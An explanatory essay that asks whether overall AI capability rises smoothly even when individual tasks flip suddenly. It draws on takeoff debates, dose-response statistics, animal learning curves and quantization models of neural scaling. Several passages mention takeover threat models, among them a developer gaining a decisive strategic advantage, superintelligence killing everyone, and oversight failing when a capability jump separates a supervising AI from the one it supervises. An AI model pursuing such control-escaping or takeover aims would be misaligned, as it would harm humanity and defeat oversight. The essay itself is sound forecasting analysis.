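# Averaging over many task thresholds: why overall AI capability may rise smoothly even if each task flips suddenly

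## What is the argument, and who makes it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have taken on human tasks one at a time, over decades. By the middle of the twentieth century, machines could calculate faster than any clerk. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Machine translation good enough for everyday use came later, and cars that drive themselves through a city came later still. Each of these tasks seems to need a different amount of skill, so AI becomes able to do them one by one as it improves.

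The argument is that AI as a whole should improve gradually even if a system goes abruptly from failing a task to doing it reliably. On this view, different tasks become doable at widely different levels of skill, so any one gain in skill adds only a few of them. Researchers and forecasters have used versions of the argument, often in only a sentence or two, in a long dispute over whether very powerful AI will arrive with any warning.

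An AI system's *capability level* is a single number for how able it is, which is a simplification because no agreed scale exists. A *task threshold* is the capability level at which a system goes from mostly failing a given task to mostly succeeding at it. *Aggregate capability* is the share of a set of tasks that a system can do, with each task counted equally or in proportion to its value. The *threshold spread* is how far apart the task thresholds lie on the capability scale. *Clustering* means that many thresholds lie close together, so many tasks flip within a small gain in capability. One possible cause is a *shared bottleneck skill*, which is a skill that many tasks require, so that a system can do none of them until that skill is good enough.

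The argument then has four premises:

1. Single tasks flip. A system goes from mostly failing a task to mostly succeeding at it over a short stretch of the capability scale.
2. Task thresholds lie far apart, with little clustering.
3. Usefulness is roughly a sum over tasks, so each new task adds its own modest share.
4. The underlying capability does not itself jump.

Proponents concede to the other side that performance on each task changes suddenly, but deny that overall capability must do the same. If performance on each task improved gradually instead, overall capability would rise even more smoothly.

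The argument depends mainly on the remaining premises, and any of them could fail alone. If thresholds cluster, a small improvement unlocks many tasks at once. If the value lies in finishing a whole chain of tasks, a system that can do nine out of ten may be worth little. And if a new method sharply raises capability, the system passes many thresholds at once, even if they are evenly spaced.

### Why the shape of the rise matters

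The dispute concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Some people expect a *discontinuity* during or just before takeoff, meaning a jump well above what the past trend of a measure would predict. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018), by the research group AI Impacts, lists many arguments for and against this. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) The group measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same gain. By this measure, chess programs jumped a little over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in technology generally, and the group had verified only around five of them.

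Measuring jumps in years also avoids a quibble about what "continuous" means. Jan Kulveit's post *Continuity Assumptions* contrasts a true mathematical step with an extremely steep but unbroken cliff, which looks the same from a distance. Kulveit thinks that differing intuitions about which of them the world contains underlie a large share of the disagreements in AI safety. For someone trying to prepare, though, a steep enough cliff is as bad as a step, because what matters is the size of the jump relative to the trend.

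The argument bears on whether a single developer could leap ahead of everybody else. According to AI Impacts, a party would arguably need a large discontinuity somewhere to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to impose its will on the rest of the world. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, the post that introduced the list, writes that somebody could take over the world without a step change in anything, but that this seems less likely. The reasoning is that under gradual progress a developer's nearest rivals have systems almost as good. Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, allows that a commanding lead could still open up for some specific reason, such as one very large research programme.

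Whether progress is smooth or sudden also affects how much warning people get. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with numbers in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019. If human-level AI will appear all at once at an unknown moment, and the average wait is two centuries, then the chance is about half a percent every year, including next year, and anybody who wants to prepare has to start now. If progress comes in many small pieces instead, the date varies much less around the average, perhaps by a tenth, and people can see it coming. Hanson's own guess that human-level AI is a century or more away now looks far too long, but this reasoning does not depend on it.

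Gradual progress would also give people weaker systems to practise on. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that researchers can experiment with precursors before any system is capable of causing a catastrophe. Some safety methods depend on this. Martin points out that a plan in which less advanced AI supervises more advanced AI will probably fail if a jump in capability separates the two. But the forum post also warns that when capability grows slowly, researchers may take each small step without evaluating it carefully, whereas a project with one obvious point of danger, like switching on a particle collider, attracts scrutiny.

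A continuous rise can still be fast. Scott Alexander's essay *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is very steep even though points a millimetre apart are close in height.

### Where the argument comes from

The idea that computers master tasks one after another is older than this argument. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec likened growing computer power to water rising over a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social skill on the peaks. Hanson already doubted the single water level, objecting in an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998) that AI ability has no particular reason to track available computing power in fields where knowledge is the limit. The same doubt applies to any single number for capability.

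As a claim about takeoff, the idea appears most directly in the 2018 list from AI Impacts, as a reply to an argument about a "human-competition threshold". According to that argument, humans do most of the world's work, and a machine slightly worse than a human adds little because people will go on using humans, while a slightly better machine can take over the work. A small improvement around the human level could therefore produce a step change in value, even if nothing in nature makes that level of intelligence special. AI would be unusual in this respect, since few inventions overtake something as ubiquitous and important as people.

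AI Impacts replies that humans vary a good deal in skill, so there is no single human level to cross. It adds that even competition with one particular person should not produce a threshold, "because there are a variety of tasks", and the gap between human and machine differs from one task to the next. A program may overtake an accountant at adding up columns years before it overtakes the same accountant at calming an anxious client. The group makes an exception for cases where a rule or circumstance forces an employer to hire either the human or the machine for the whole job.

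Elsewhere in the list, the group adds that machines seldom have to replace people all at once. For example, drivers let a computer find the route while they steer. This only works when one party can use the other's ability. A computer that reacts very fast but cannot drive safely can't give the human driver its fast reactions.

The whole argument starts from the reply on human competition, which is only a couple of sentences long and gives no measurement of how much the gap varies. The amount matters, because thresholds that differ only slightly would still produce something close to a jump. AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some dimension of thinking that matters everywhere, and it treats the wider question as open.

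Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), published the essay "Takeoff speeds" in the same month. Grace remarks that he had basically the same idea at the same time. The essay became the standard statement of the gradual view, and Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor in arguing for that view. Christiano's case rests on developers' effort, not on scattered thresholds. He argues that before anybody builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world almost as much. Developers try to make their systems as useful as they can, so if some general ability is very valuable, they will find a clumsy form of it early and accept a loss of speed or a higher cost to get it.

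This supports the premise that the underlying capability does not jump, but it is little evidence of how far apart the thresholds of different tasks lie. The essay comes closest to discussing sudden flips in a passage on whether understanding "clicks" all at once, which Christiano sums up by admitting that he does not yet understand the argument.

Hanson had reached a similar conclusion from the history of invention. In the AI Impacts interview, Hanson says that most innovation consists of many small advances and an occasional bigger one. The record of the best locomotive at each date, going back to about 1800, shows some jumps, but the biggest make up a small fraction of the total improvement. A large insight also tends to need many small complementary ones before it works, so its effect is gradual.

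Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, separates this claim about inventions from the engineer Eric Drexler's prediction that powerful AI will take the form of many narrow services, often from separate firms. Critics answer that one broad system will be more efficient. If they are right, the spread of thresholds matters more, because separate services improve on separate schedules, which smooths the total even if their thresholds coincide. With one general system behind every task, an upgrade reaches all of them at once, and only the spread of thresholds can prevent a jump in the total.

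### Components instead of tasks

Martin makes a version of the argument about the components of a technology. Each component innovation goes from not working to working over a short interval. But a technology has many components, and engineers can usually get somewhat good results without some of them, so usefulness plotted against effort looks continuous. If people will be able to do something well in a year, they will usually be able to do it slightly less well a little before then.

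Martin uses guns as a typical case. Early guns were worse than crossbows. The fifteenth-century arquebus was easier to use and did more damage, but it fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and then rifles followed. Individual inventions appeared over fairly short intervals, but guns improved roughly continuously overall, even when progress sped up greatly during the industrial revolution.

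In heavier-than-air flight, by contrast, the Wright brothers made a quick series of breakthroughs, with a wind tunnel for testing wing shapes, a light enough engine and a method of control. Martin attributes this mostly to how little effort the world was then putting into flight, which let a few people get far ahead. There are also few stages between not flying and flying, apart from gliders.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception, because physically nothing happens until many pieces are in place. Martin imagines the wartime Manhattan Project with its uranium but without the calculations needed to simulate an implosion, and concludes that it would have had some mostly useless metal. The example is wrong on one detail, since the uranium bomb of 1945 used a simpler gun design that needed no implosion. The general point still holds, because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies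 out.

Martin reasons that AI is too valuable for neglect to explain a jump, so the question becomes whether AI resembles guns or bombs. That question exposes a difference between the two versions of the argument. The value of separate tasks adds up, since a system that cannot drive can still translate, and the translation is worth just as much. But one missing component can stop all the others from working, so the component version must also assume that a technology still works tolerably well with a part missing.

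Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubt that this holds for intelligence. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* (2025), they answer the title question "Probably" and use nuclear fission to show how a smooth cause can have an abrupt effect. Adding a little uranium to a pile can move the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces from just below one to just above one. The underlying mechanics stay the same, but a reaction that would have died out now grows exponentially. They suspect that AI may likewise lack some piece, and that a system that gained it would pull ahead of its competitors, but they stress that nobody knows enough about intelligence to say how near that point is.

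The analogy is meant to show that a quantity can rise smoothly and still have sudden effects. It fits best where those effects feed back into their own cause, as when AI systems build better AI systems. An ordinary list of tasks has no such loop, since learning to translate does not teach a program to drive. Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a fast takeoff. They see possible thresholds as a reason to act early, because waiting until AI is a little better than every human at every mental task might leave very little time.

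Martin illustrates the disagreement with a hypothetical system that perceives well, understands language, accumulates knowledge and discovers new kinds of action, but is mediocre or bad at managing its own mental activity. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with a system that is good at all of these things, while MIRI's researchers would expect it to be much less capable.

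## How can many sudden steps add up to a smooth curve?

Toxicologists worked out this arithmetic long before anyone applied it to AI. An insect exposed to a poison either dies or survives. But when experimenters give different doses to different batches of insects and plot the share that dies, they usually get a smooth S-shaped curve. *The Calculation of the Dosage-Mortality Curve* (Bliss, 1935) explains this by supposing that each animal has its own lethal dose, the smallest dose that will kill it. The curve then shows, for each dose, the share of animals whose lethal dose is at or below that amount, and it climbs gradually because lethal doses differ from animal to animal.

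The same reasoning applies to AI, with tasks in place of animals and capability in place of dose.

### Counting the thresholds already passed

Suppose there are N tasks. Task i has a threshold θ_i and a weight w_i, which is its share of the total value, so the weights add up to 1. If a system always fails a task below the threshold and always succeeds from the threshold upwards, then aggregate capability at capability level c is

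A(c) = the sum of w_i over all tasks with θ_i ≤ c.

Statisticians call this the cumulative distribution of the thresholds. Its slope at any point is the density of thresholds there, meaning the weight per unit of the scale. Overall capability therefore rises steeply where thresholds are close together and stays flat where there are none.

If all N tasks count equally and no two thresholds coincide, each flip raises the average score by 1/N. With 1,000 tasks, each step is 0.1 percentage points. If 50 of those tasks share one threshold, the score jumps by 5 percentage points there.

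The 1/N limit holds only if capability rises finely enough to pass thresholds one at a time. Developers release new models at intervals, and one release may pass 200 thresholds together. A release can raise the average score by at most its improvement on the capability scale multiplied by the highest density of thresholds within that range. The argument for a smooth curve therefore has to assume that the underlying capability does not jump.

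The formula also assumes that any system past a task's threshold can do that task. If newer systems sometimes fail at tasks that older ones could do, aggregate capability changes by the gains minus the losses.

Bliss found that the curve is usually lopsided when experimenters plot deaths against the dose itself, but in most cases becomes symmetrical when they use the logarithm of the dose, so that each doubling is an equal step. On this scale, the spread of thresholds is measured as a ratio of doses. In an example from Hattis (1999), one standard deviation in people's thresholds for a chemical corresponds to slightly more than a threefold change in dose.

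Capability has no agreed unit, unlike a toxicologist's dose, which can be weighed. Anyone can therefore make the curve as straight as they like by stretching some parts of the capability scale and squeezing others. This doesn't change the order in which systems master tasks, or the dates on which they do so, so it is more useful to express the spread of thresholds relative to how far capability moves in a year, or from one release to the next.

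### How much does the spread matter?

The calculation is simplest when the thresholds follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Let μ be the average threshold and σ the standard deviation, which measures the threshold spread. The share of tasks done is then F((c − μ)/σ), where F is the cumulative normal curve. SAS's *The PROBIT Procedure*, a manual page for statistical software, gives the same formula for the chance that a dose exceeds an animal's tolerance.

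A normal distribution has 10% of its total below the point 1.28 standard deviations under the average, and 90% below the point 1.28 standard deviations above it. Going from 10% to 90% of tasks therefore takes 2.56 standard deviations of progress. If capability rises by one unit a year, a spread of 2 units makes this last 5.1 years, and a spread of 0.2 units makes it last about six months. (The steady pace is only for the sake of the arithmetic, since capability may well speed up.)

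| Threshold spread (σ) | Time from 10% to 90% of tasks | Largest gain in one month | Largest gain from a sudden jump of half a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 5.1 years | 1.7% of tasks | 10% of tasks |
| 1 unit | 2.6 years | 3.3% of tasks | 20% of tasks |
| 0.2 units | 6 months | 16.5% of tasks | 79% of tasks |

This table doesn't include the number of tasks. Increasing the number from one thousand to ten thousand makes each step smaller, but with a spread of 0.2 units the rise still takes six months. AI Impacts' reply that there are many different tasks is therefore incomplete.

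The spread also determines how much warning people get. Suppose somebody starts paying attention when AI can do 1% of tasks. AI will take a little over two more years to reach 10% if the spread is 2 units, but only two and a half months if it is 0.2 units.

In principle, forecasters could estimate the spread of task thresholds from early results, much as Bliss did for poisons. If one concentration of a fumigant kills 20 of 40 beetles, it lies at the middle of the distribution. If a stronger one kills 38 of 40, or 95%, it lies 1.645 standard deviations higher, so dividing the gap between the two concentrations by 1.645 gives the standard deviation. Suppose AI does 5% of tasks this year and 10% next year. If the thresholds are normally distributed, capability has moved 0.36 standard deviations in that year, and at the same pace it would reach half of all tasks about three and a half years later.

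That forecast depends heavily on the thresholds following a bell curve. The results so far only show thresholds that systems have already passed, and the rest may be distributed differently. Bliss could check the higher thresholds by giving other beetles a larger dose, but nobody can test an AI system more capable than those that exist.

A wide spread does not guarantee a smooth rise. Suppose half the thresholds form one tight clump and half form another, four units away, with a spread of 0.2 within each clump. The standard deviation of the whole set is about 2, the same as in the table's smoothest case. But overall capability would rise sharply within about six months, barely move for three years, and then rise sharply again. Because such different patterns can have the same standard deviation, anyone testing the argument needs to look at the whole distribution.

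*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) describes a theoretical model of language models that produces uneven curves of this sort. In the model, skills build on simpler skills. Success at a single task rises sharply once the network's size crosses that task's threshold, but average success can level off for a while because of how the tasks are distributed across the hierarchy of skills. The paper compares this with the plateau in the best scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models. The theoretical plateau follows from the assumed hierarchy, so it is evidence that plateaus are possible but little evidence of how common they are.

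### What if single tasks improve gradually?

Few tasks flip from failure to success at a single point. As a system improves, it may succeed at a task one time in ten, then half the time, then nearly always. We can model this by setting the chance of success at task i to F((c − θ_i)/s), where s is the width of the single-task curve. A small s means a sudden flip.

If the thresholds are also normally distributed, with spread σ, the average over all tasks is another normal curve, with width √(s² + σ²). Each task's gradual curve behaves like a sharp threshold that shifts on every attempt by a random amount with standard deviation s. The attempt succeeds if the shifted threshold is at or below c. For a task picked at random, the shifted threshold is the sum of two independent random quantities, the task's own threshold and the random shift. Their variances add, and the width is the square root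 of the total.

If single-task curves have a width of 0.5 units, each task goes from 10% to 90% success in about 15 months. With a threshold spread of 2 units, the average then takes 5.3 years to make the same climb, compared with 5.1 years if each task flipped suddenly. With a spread of 0.2 units, it takes 1.4 years instead of six months. Gradual improvement on single tasks therefore matters most when the thresholds are close together. The average can never rise from 10% to 90% faster than a single task does.

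The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* plots a similar example with five imaginary people, who make more errors as problems get harder. Their error curves are equally steep but rise at different levels of difficulty. Averaging their error rates at each difficulty gives a much shallower curve than any one person's. Averaging the difficulties at which they reach a given error rate instead recovers the original steepness.

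A group's average can change much more slowly than the individuals in it. *Dichotomous or binary responses*, a chapter in a statistics textbook, analyses 294 patients who took one of two drugs for a toenail infection and were checked repeatedly to see whether the nail had separated from its bed. For any one patient on the drug itraconazole, the estimated odds of a separated nail fell by 32% a month. For the group as a whole, the odds fell by only 16% a month. Both figures are right. The group's odds fell more slowly because patients differed so much in how prone they were to the problem.

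The width formula roughly predicts the gap. The chapter uses logistic curves, which have nearly the same shape as normal ones, with a standard deviation of 1.81 on the model's scale. The patients' starting points have a standard deviation of 4.0. The combined width is 4.4, so the group curve should be about 0.41 times as steep as an individual one. This means the group's odds should fall by 15% a month, compared with the estimated 16%.

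### What if a few tasks carry most of the value?

So far every task has counted equally. Real tasks differ enormously in value, which can make the overall curve less smooth. Suppose one task out of 100 carries 30% of the total value. When a system masters that task, aggregate capability, measured as a share of total value, jumps by 30 percentage points, however widely the other thresholds are spread.

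A common way to summarise unequal weights is the effective number of tasks, which is one divided by the sum of the squared weights (1/Σw_i²). For 100 equally weighted tasks, it is 100. In the unequal example, the large task contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum and the other 99 together contribute about 0.005, so the effective number is about 10.5.

The effective number of tasks determines how far the actual staircase is likely to stray from a smooth curve. Suppose each threshold is drawn independently from the same distribution. When the smooth curve is at 50%, the actual value will typically differ from it by 0.5 divided by the square root of the effective number. That is 5 percentage points for 100 equal tasks and about 15 for the unequal set, which is equivalent to only ten or eleven equal tasks.

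Adding more tasks smooths the curve less when the tasks differ greatly in value. Suppose the most valuable task is worth twice as much as the second, three times as much as the third, and so on. With 100 tasks, the effective number of tasks is about 16, and the top task accounts for 19% of the total value. With 1,000 tasks, the effective number rises only to 34, and the top task still accounts for 13%.

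The effective number also has to be read alongside the largest weight, because an effective number of 10.5 suggests steps of just under 10%, but the unequal example contains a step of 30%. The calculation assumes that the thresholds are independent. If the tasks share a bottleneck skill, even many equally valuable tasks can behave like only a few.

### Does a smooth average mean that each task improves smoothly?

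The reverse inference, from a smooth total to smooth individual curves, is tempting, but it fails.

By the width formula, sudden flips (s = 0) with a threshold spread of 2 produce an average curve of width 2. Identical thresholds (σ = 0) with gradual single-task curves of width 2 produce an average that matches it at every point, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the average alone, however much data we have.

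Dose-response curves have the same ambiguity. Bliss notes that experimenters usually cannot find an animal's exact lethal dose, since each animal shows only whether one dose killed it. The curve could look the same if all the beetles were identical and each one's chance of death rose with the dose. Bliss acknowledges that interpretations of the curve vary widely and chooses to read it as showing differences between individuals.

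Psychologists have argued for decades about what averaged learning curves show, because they want to know whether learning is gradual or sudden. William Estes gave the standard warning in 1956. According to Smith and Ell's *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* (2015), he pointed out that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average curve, and concluded that averaged data generally cannot reveal how individuals learn.

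Smith and Ell simulated 50 learners, each of whom guessed at random until a sudden insight and then answered almost perfectly. The insights came at different times, centred on the middle of a session of 100 short blocks. The average across learners rose gradually over the whole session, although no single learner improved gradually. When Smith and Ell lined the learners up by the block at which each began to succeed, the sudden jump reappeared in the average.

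They then lined up real people's results in the same way. In one experiment, participants sorted striped patterns into two categories according to a hidden rule. Their accuracy jumped by 40 percentage points from one block of six trials to the next, from near chance to nearly perfect. In a second experiment with different patterns, accuracy jumped by 38 points.

Lining learners up like this can exaggerate a jump. If the researcher defines the starting point as the first block of sustained success, the blocks just before it can't include a success, even a lucky one. Smith and Ell checked for this by simulating 676 combinations of accuracy before and after the change, 10,000 times each, and found that nearly all of the leap in their human data was real. Lining up AI test results by the first model to pass each question can exaggerate a jump in the same way.

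Learning in animals is more contested. In 2004 Charles Gallistel, Stephen Fairhurst and Peter Balsam argued that the gradual learning curve in textbooks was largely a product of averaging. They reexamined the records of individual animals in a range of standard experiments, including pigeons pecking a key and rabbits learning to blink at a signal. They fitted each animal's record with a curve that could be either gradual or almost a step, and looked for the trial at which its behaviour changed most. Individual animals generally changed more abruptly than theories of gradual learning predict.

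Harris (2011), in *The acquisition of conditioned responding*, accepts their point about averages and explains how an average can mislead. Suppose that each animal has a 5% chance on every trial of suddenly learning the whole task. After 10 trials 40% of the animals will have learned it, after 20 trials 64%, and after 50 trials 92%. If every animal instead learns gradually, closing 5% of the remaining gap to full performance on each trial, the average performance is exactly the same.

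But when Harris looked at individual animals, they seemed to learn gradually. Harris trained 23 rats to expect food after a light or sound, with 20 trials a day for 18 days, and counted how often each rat checked the food tray. The analysis covered 22 of them, because one all but stopped responding. The rats began to respond anywhere from trial 3 to trial 113, and their response rates then rose fairly slowly. A typical rat took 75 trials, nearly four days, to go from 10% to 90% of its final rate. Harris also cites a 2008 study by Kehoe and colleagues, in which the strength of individual rabbits' eye responses grew continuously.

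Individual records are also hard to interpret. A rat's behaviour varies so much from trial to trial that Harris's fitted curves explained only about 30% of the variation on average. *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation* reports that most changes in 20 rodents took about 10 to 20 trials, and some happened almost from one trial to the next. But the method pooled 19 trials at a time, which could make a sudden step appear to take about that many trials. Some animals also got worse temporarily after improving. Estes and Maddox (2005), in *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, compared the risks of relying on individual data with those of relying on averages.

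One answer probably doesn't fit all learners. Glautier (2013), in *Revisiting the learning curve (once again)*, examined people learning to predict an outcome from cues. Some found the solution at once, some found it after several trials, and others improved slowly. Glautier suggests that task structure may also shape the curve. If some parts of a task are easier than others, progress on the whole task is already an average over its parts.

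The choice of measure can also affect how sudden learning looks. Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022), in *Slow or sudden*, describe experiments in which mice learned to lick after one tone and hold back after another. On ordinary trials, with a water reward, the mice improved slowly. On occasional trials without a reward, the same mice showed much earlier that they could tell the tones apart. Moore and Kuchibhotla conclude that the animals acquire the knowledge quickly but only later use it consistently. They add that averaging even a single animal's results over a whole session can hide a quick change.

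An AI's average score can rise steadily even if its performance on every question flips suddenly. A steady rise in the average supports the claim that overall capability has risen smoothly, but it doesn't show that any single ability will improve gradually. Someone worried that AI could design a dangerous virus needs to track that ability separately, because it could appear suddenly while the average hardly moves.

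AI researchers have one advantage over Bliss, who could not retest a beetle after it died. They can save copies of a neural network throughout its training and test each copy on the same task as often as they like.

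## Do neural networks learn in steps that average out?

When researchers test saved copies of a network, they find both smooth and sudden change. They usually measure overall performance by *loss*, a penalty for bad predictions. A language model's *pretraining loss* is how badly it predicts unseen text after its first stage of training. As developers enlarge a network or give it more data, average loss tends to follow a *power law*, in which each doubling of size or data cuts the loss by about the same percentage, but particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly.

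*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that average loss is smooth because it combines a great many small jumps. This applies the argument about task thresholds to the skills inside one network. Experimenters can test this version more directly than the one about AI as a whole, because they can construct training data in which they know every skill and how often it occurs.

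### Why would separate skills give a smooth curve?

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as recalling a fact or adding two numbers, and that a network either has a given piece or lacks it. They call these pieces *quanta*, after Max Planck's proposal that energy comes in discrete chunks. Some quanta help with far more predictions than others, and a well-trained network learns the most used ones first. Finally, they assume that use follows a power law, in which the k-th most used quantum helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1). The positive number α sets how quickly use drops off down the list.

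Suppose that each prediction depends on only one skill, and that learning a skill cuts the loss by the same amount wherever it applies. The removable loss that remains after n skills is then the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

loss left after n skills = (sum of k^−(α+1) over all k greater than n) ÷ (sum of k^−(α+1) over all k).

For large n, the top sum is close to the area under the curve k^−(α+1) from n onwards, which is n^−α/α. The loss left therefore falls roughly as n^−α, a smooth power law, even though every skill arrives in a single step. (Some loss always remains, because nobody can predict text perfectly.)

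With α = 1, the frequencies are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to about 1.645. The first skill makes up 1/1.645 of the total, or 61%. After one skill 39% of the removable loss remains, after ten skills 5.8%, and after 100 skills 0.6%. Between the tenth skill and the hundredth the loss falls about tenfold, as the power law predicts. But the curve starts with a single drop of 61%, so steps stay visible where a few skills account for much of the loss.

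A smaller α spreads the weight over more skills. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of α, one from an experiment with artificial data and one that Michaud and colleagues measured in language models. The last column is the effective number of skills, calculated in the same way as the effective number of tasks.

| α | Loss left after 1 skill | After 10 skills | After 100 skills | Effective number of skills |
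|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 2.5 |
| 0.4 (artificial data) | 68% | 31% | 13% | 7.7 |
| 0.083 (language models) | 92% | 78% | 65% | 105 |

At the language-model value, the first skill removes only 8% of the loss, and a network must learn about 2,400 skills to remove half of it. If the model is right about language, individual skills should be almost impossible to see in the average.

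The number of skills a network can learn depends on its size and its training data. If each skill takes up the same number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers in a network), a network with twice as many parameters can hold twice as many skills. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, a skill that is 100 times rarer needs a dataset 100 times larger. The data threshold for the kth most common skill is therefore proportional to k^(α+1). With α = 1, the hundredth skill needs 10,000 times as much data as the first.

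The total is smooth because these thresholds are widely scattered, which follows from the assumed power law. If training data used every skill equally often, and all were equally hard, a network would learn them at about the same point and the loss would drop suddenly. The quantization model shows how unequal use can spread thresholds out, but experiments are needed to test whether real skills are separate and whether their use is this unequal.

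### What happens when researchers know every skill?

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial problem called *multitask sparse parity*. The network receives a string of ones and zeros. The first part of the string indicates which of 500 subtasks to do, and the rest is 100 random bits. Each subtask has its own set of three positions among the 100, which the network has to discover from examples. The correct answer depends on whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even.

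The subtask frequencies follow a power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples and appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest. The top three together make up 55%.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly. The same thing happened across networks of different sizes, from 10 to 500 artificial neurons, and across training sets of different sizes, from ten thousand to five million examples. A network learned a given subtask only when the network or its training set was above a certain size.

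The details fitted less well. The theory predicted that loss would fall as a power of training time, with an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was about 0.45. Rare subtasks took longer to learn than common ones, but the difference was smaller than the theory assumed. The relation between loss and network size was also noisier than the relation between loss and data, perhaps because a network's random starting values affect which subtasks it learns.

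Parity is also close to an ideal case for sudden learning. Someone who knows two of the three secret positions can do no better than chance, because the third bit can reverse the answer. Partial knowledge is this useless in few real tasks. The experiment shows that sudden learning can produce a smooth average, but the researchers chose a task that was likely to be learned suddenly.

### Can the timing of each jump be predicted?

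Michaud and colleagues assumed that skills arrive abruptly and in order of use. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derived both from the mathematics of training. In their simplified model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which play the part of two layers in a network. The larger one number is, the faster training changes the other. A skill therefore grows very slowly at first, speeds up, and levels off when nothing is left to correct. Its strength after training time T is

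strength of skill k = 1 ÷ (1 + C·e^(−r·p_k·T)),

where 1 means complete mastery, p_k is the skill's frequency, C depends on its strength at the start and r depends on the speed of training.

Frequency and time appear in this formula only as a product, so a skill that is half as common follows the same S-shaped curve at half the speed. With α = 0.6, the fifth skill is 13 times rarer than the first, so it takes 13 times as long to emerge and 13 times as long to rise. Whether a rise counts as sudden depends on how long the network has already been training.

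The formula also suggests why early steps are easier to see than later ones. On a logarithmic scale of training time, all the rises are equally wide, but their starting points get closer together. With α = 0.6, the second skill takes three times as long to emerge as the first, while the fifth takes only 1.4 times as long as the fourth. So the later rises overlap, and the total becomes smoother.

A real network has to discover each skill, whereas the simplified model has the skills built in. Nam and colleagues allowed for this by training a network on a single parity skill and fitting one constant for each resource: training time, data and network size. Discovery slowed learning by a factor of 22, and each skill required about 800 examples and four artificial neurons. They then trained networks on five skills. Without further fitting, the model roughly predicted when each skill emerged as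 they increased any one of the resources. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the times at which skills emerged also followed the predicted power law.

The real networks took longer to finish learning each skill than the model predicts, because several neurons contributed to it and some of them learned slowly. With little data, they learned less of the rare skills than predicted and then learned them more abruptly. Small networks sometimes learned a rare skill instead of a common one, so their order of learning was less reliable.

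Later work with artificial tasks confirmed that the steps average out, but revised the earlier account of when they happen. In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks. The average loss took 22.6 times as long to drop as the loss on the median task. The network tended to learn more common tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

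Minniti and colleagues add difficulty to the theory. In their version, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty divided by its frequency, and difficulty depends on which skills the network has already learned. The loss on a task that needs two skills can then fall in two drops with a plateau between them, as it did on one of their tasks. They also measured how loss depends on network size and on the amount of data. The exponents for network size came within 6% of the theory's predictions. Those for data were off by 10% to 27%, and the results depended on which part of the curve the researchers fitted.

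*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), which Michaud co-wrote, found that the original model has a more general problem with timing. It predicts well how loss falls with network size but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training time. The paper offers a "Domino" model in which the number of skills learned grows in proportion to training time, so skills arrive at regular intervals even as they get rarer. This matches published measurements better, although the paper doesn't claim that it is a full description. The total is smooth in both models, but they give different forecasts of when the next skill will arrive.

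### Do language models contain discrete skills?

Nobody has a list of the skills that language requires, so the evidence from language models is much less direct. Michaud and colleagues studied seven models from the Pythia family, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, and recorded their loss on about 10 million *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The α of 0.083 in the table comes from the six smallest models, and the largest did not fit the trend.

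For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, as the theory implies for predictions that depend on a single skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these predictions draw on many skills, each of which helps a little. They call the two kinds of token *monogenic* and *polygenic*, after the terms in genetics for traits determined by one gene or by many.

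This explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because researchers can attribute a sharp drop to one skill and a gradual decline to many. Bliss's dose-response curves have the same ambiguity, but here it applies to a single token. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. Even the sharp drops could be noise, since they had only one trained model of each size.

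Some rival explanations of the power law don't require discrete skills. In one, a network approximates a smooth function more finely as it grows. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* uses percolation theory from physics to unify that explanation with the one based on quanta.

Michaud and colleagues tried to find the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, and for each one calculated the *gradient*, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. They then grouped tokens with similar gradients, reasoning that the model probably uses the same internal mechanism to predict them. Many of the 400 groups made sense, including one made up of tokens that continued a numbered sequence.

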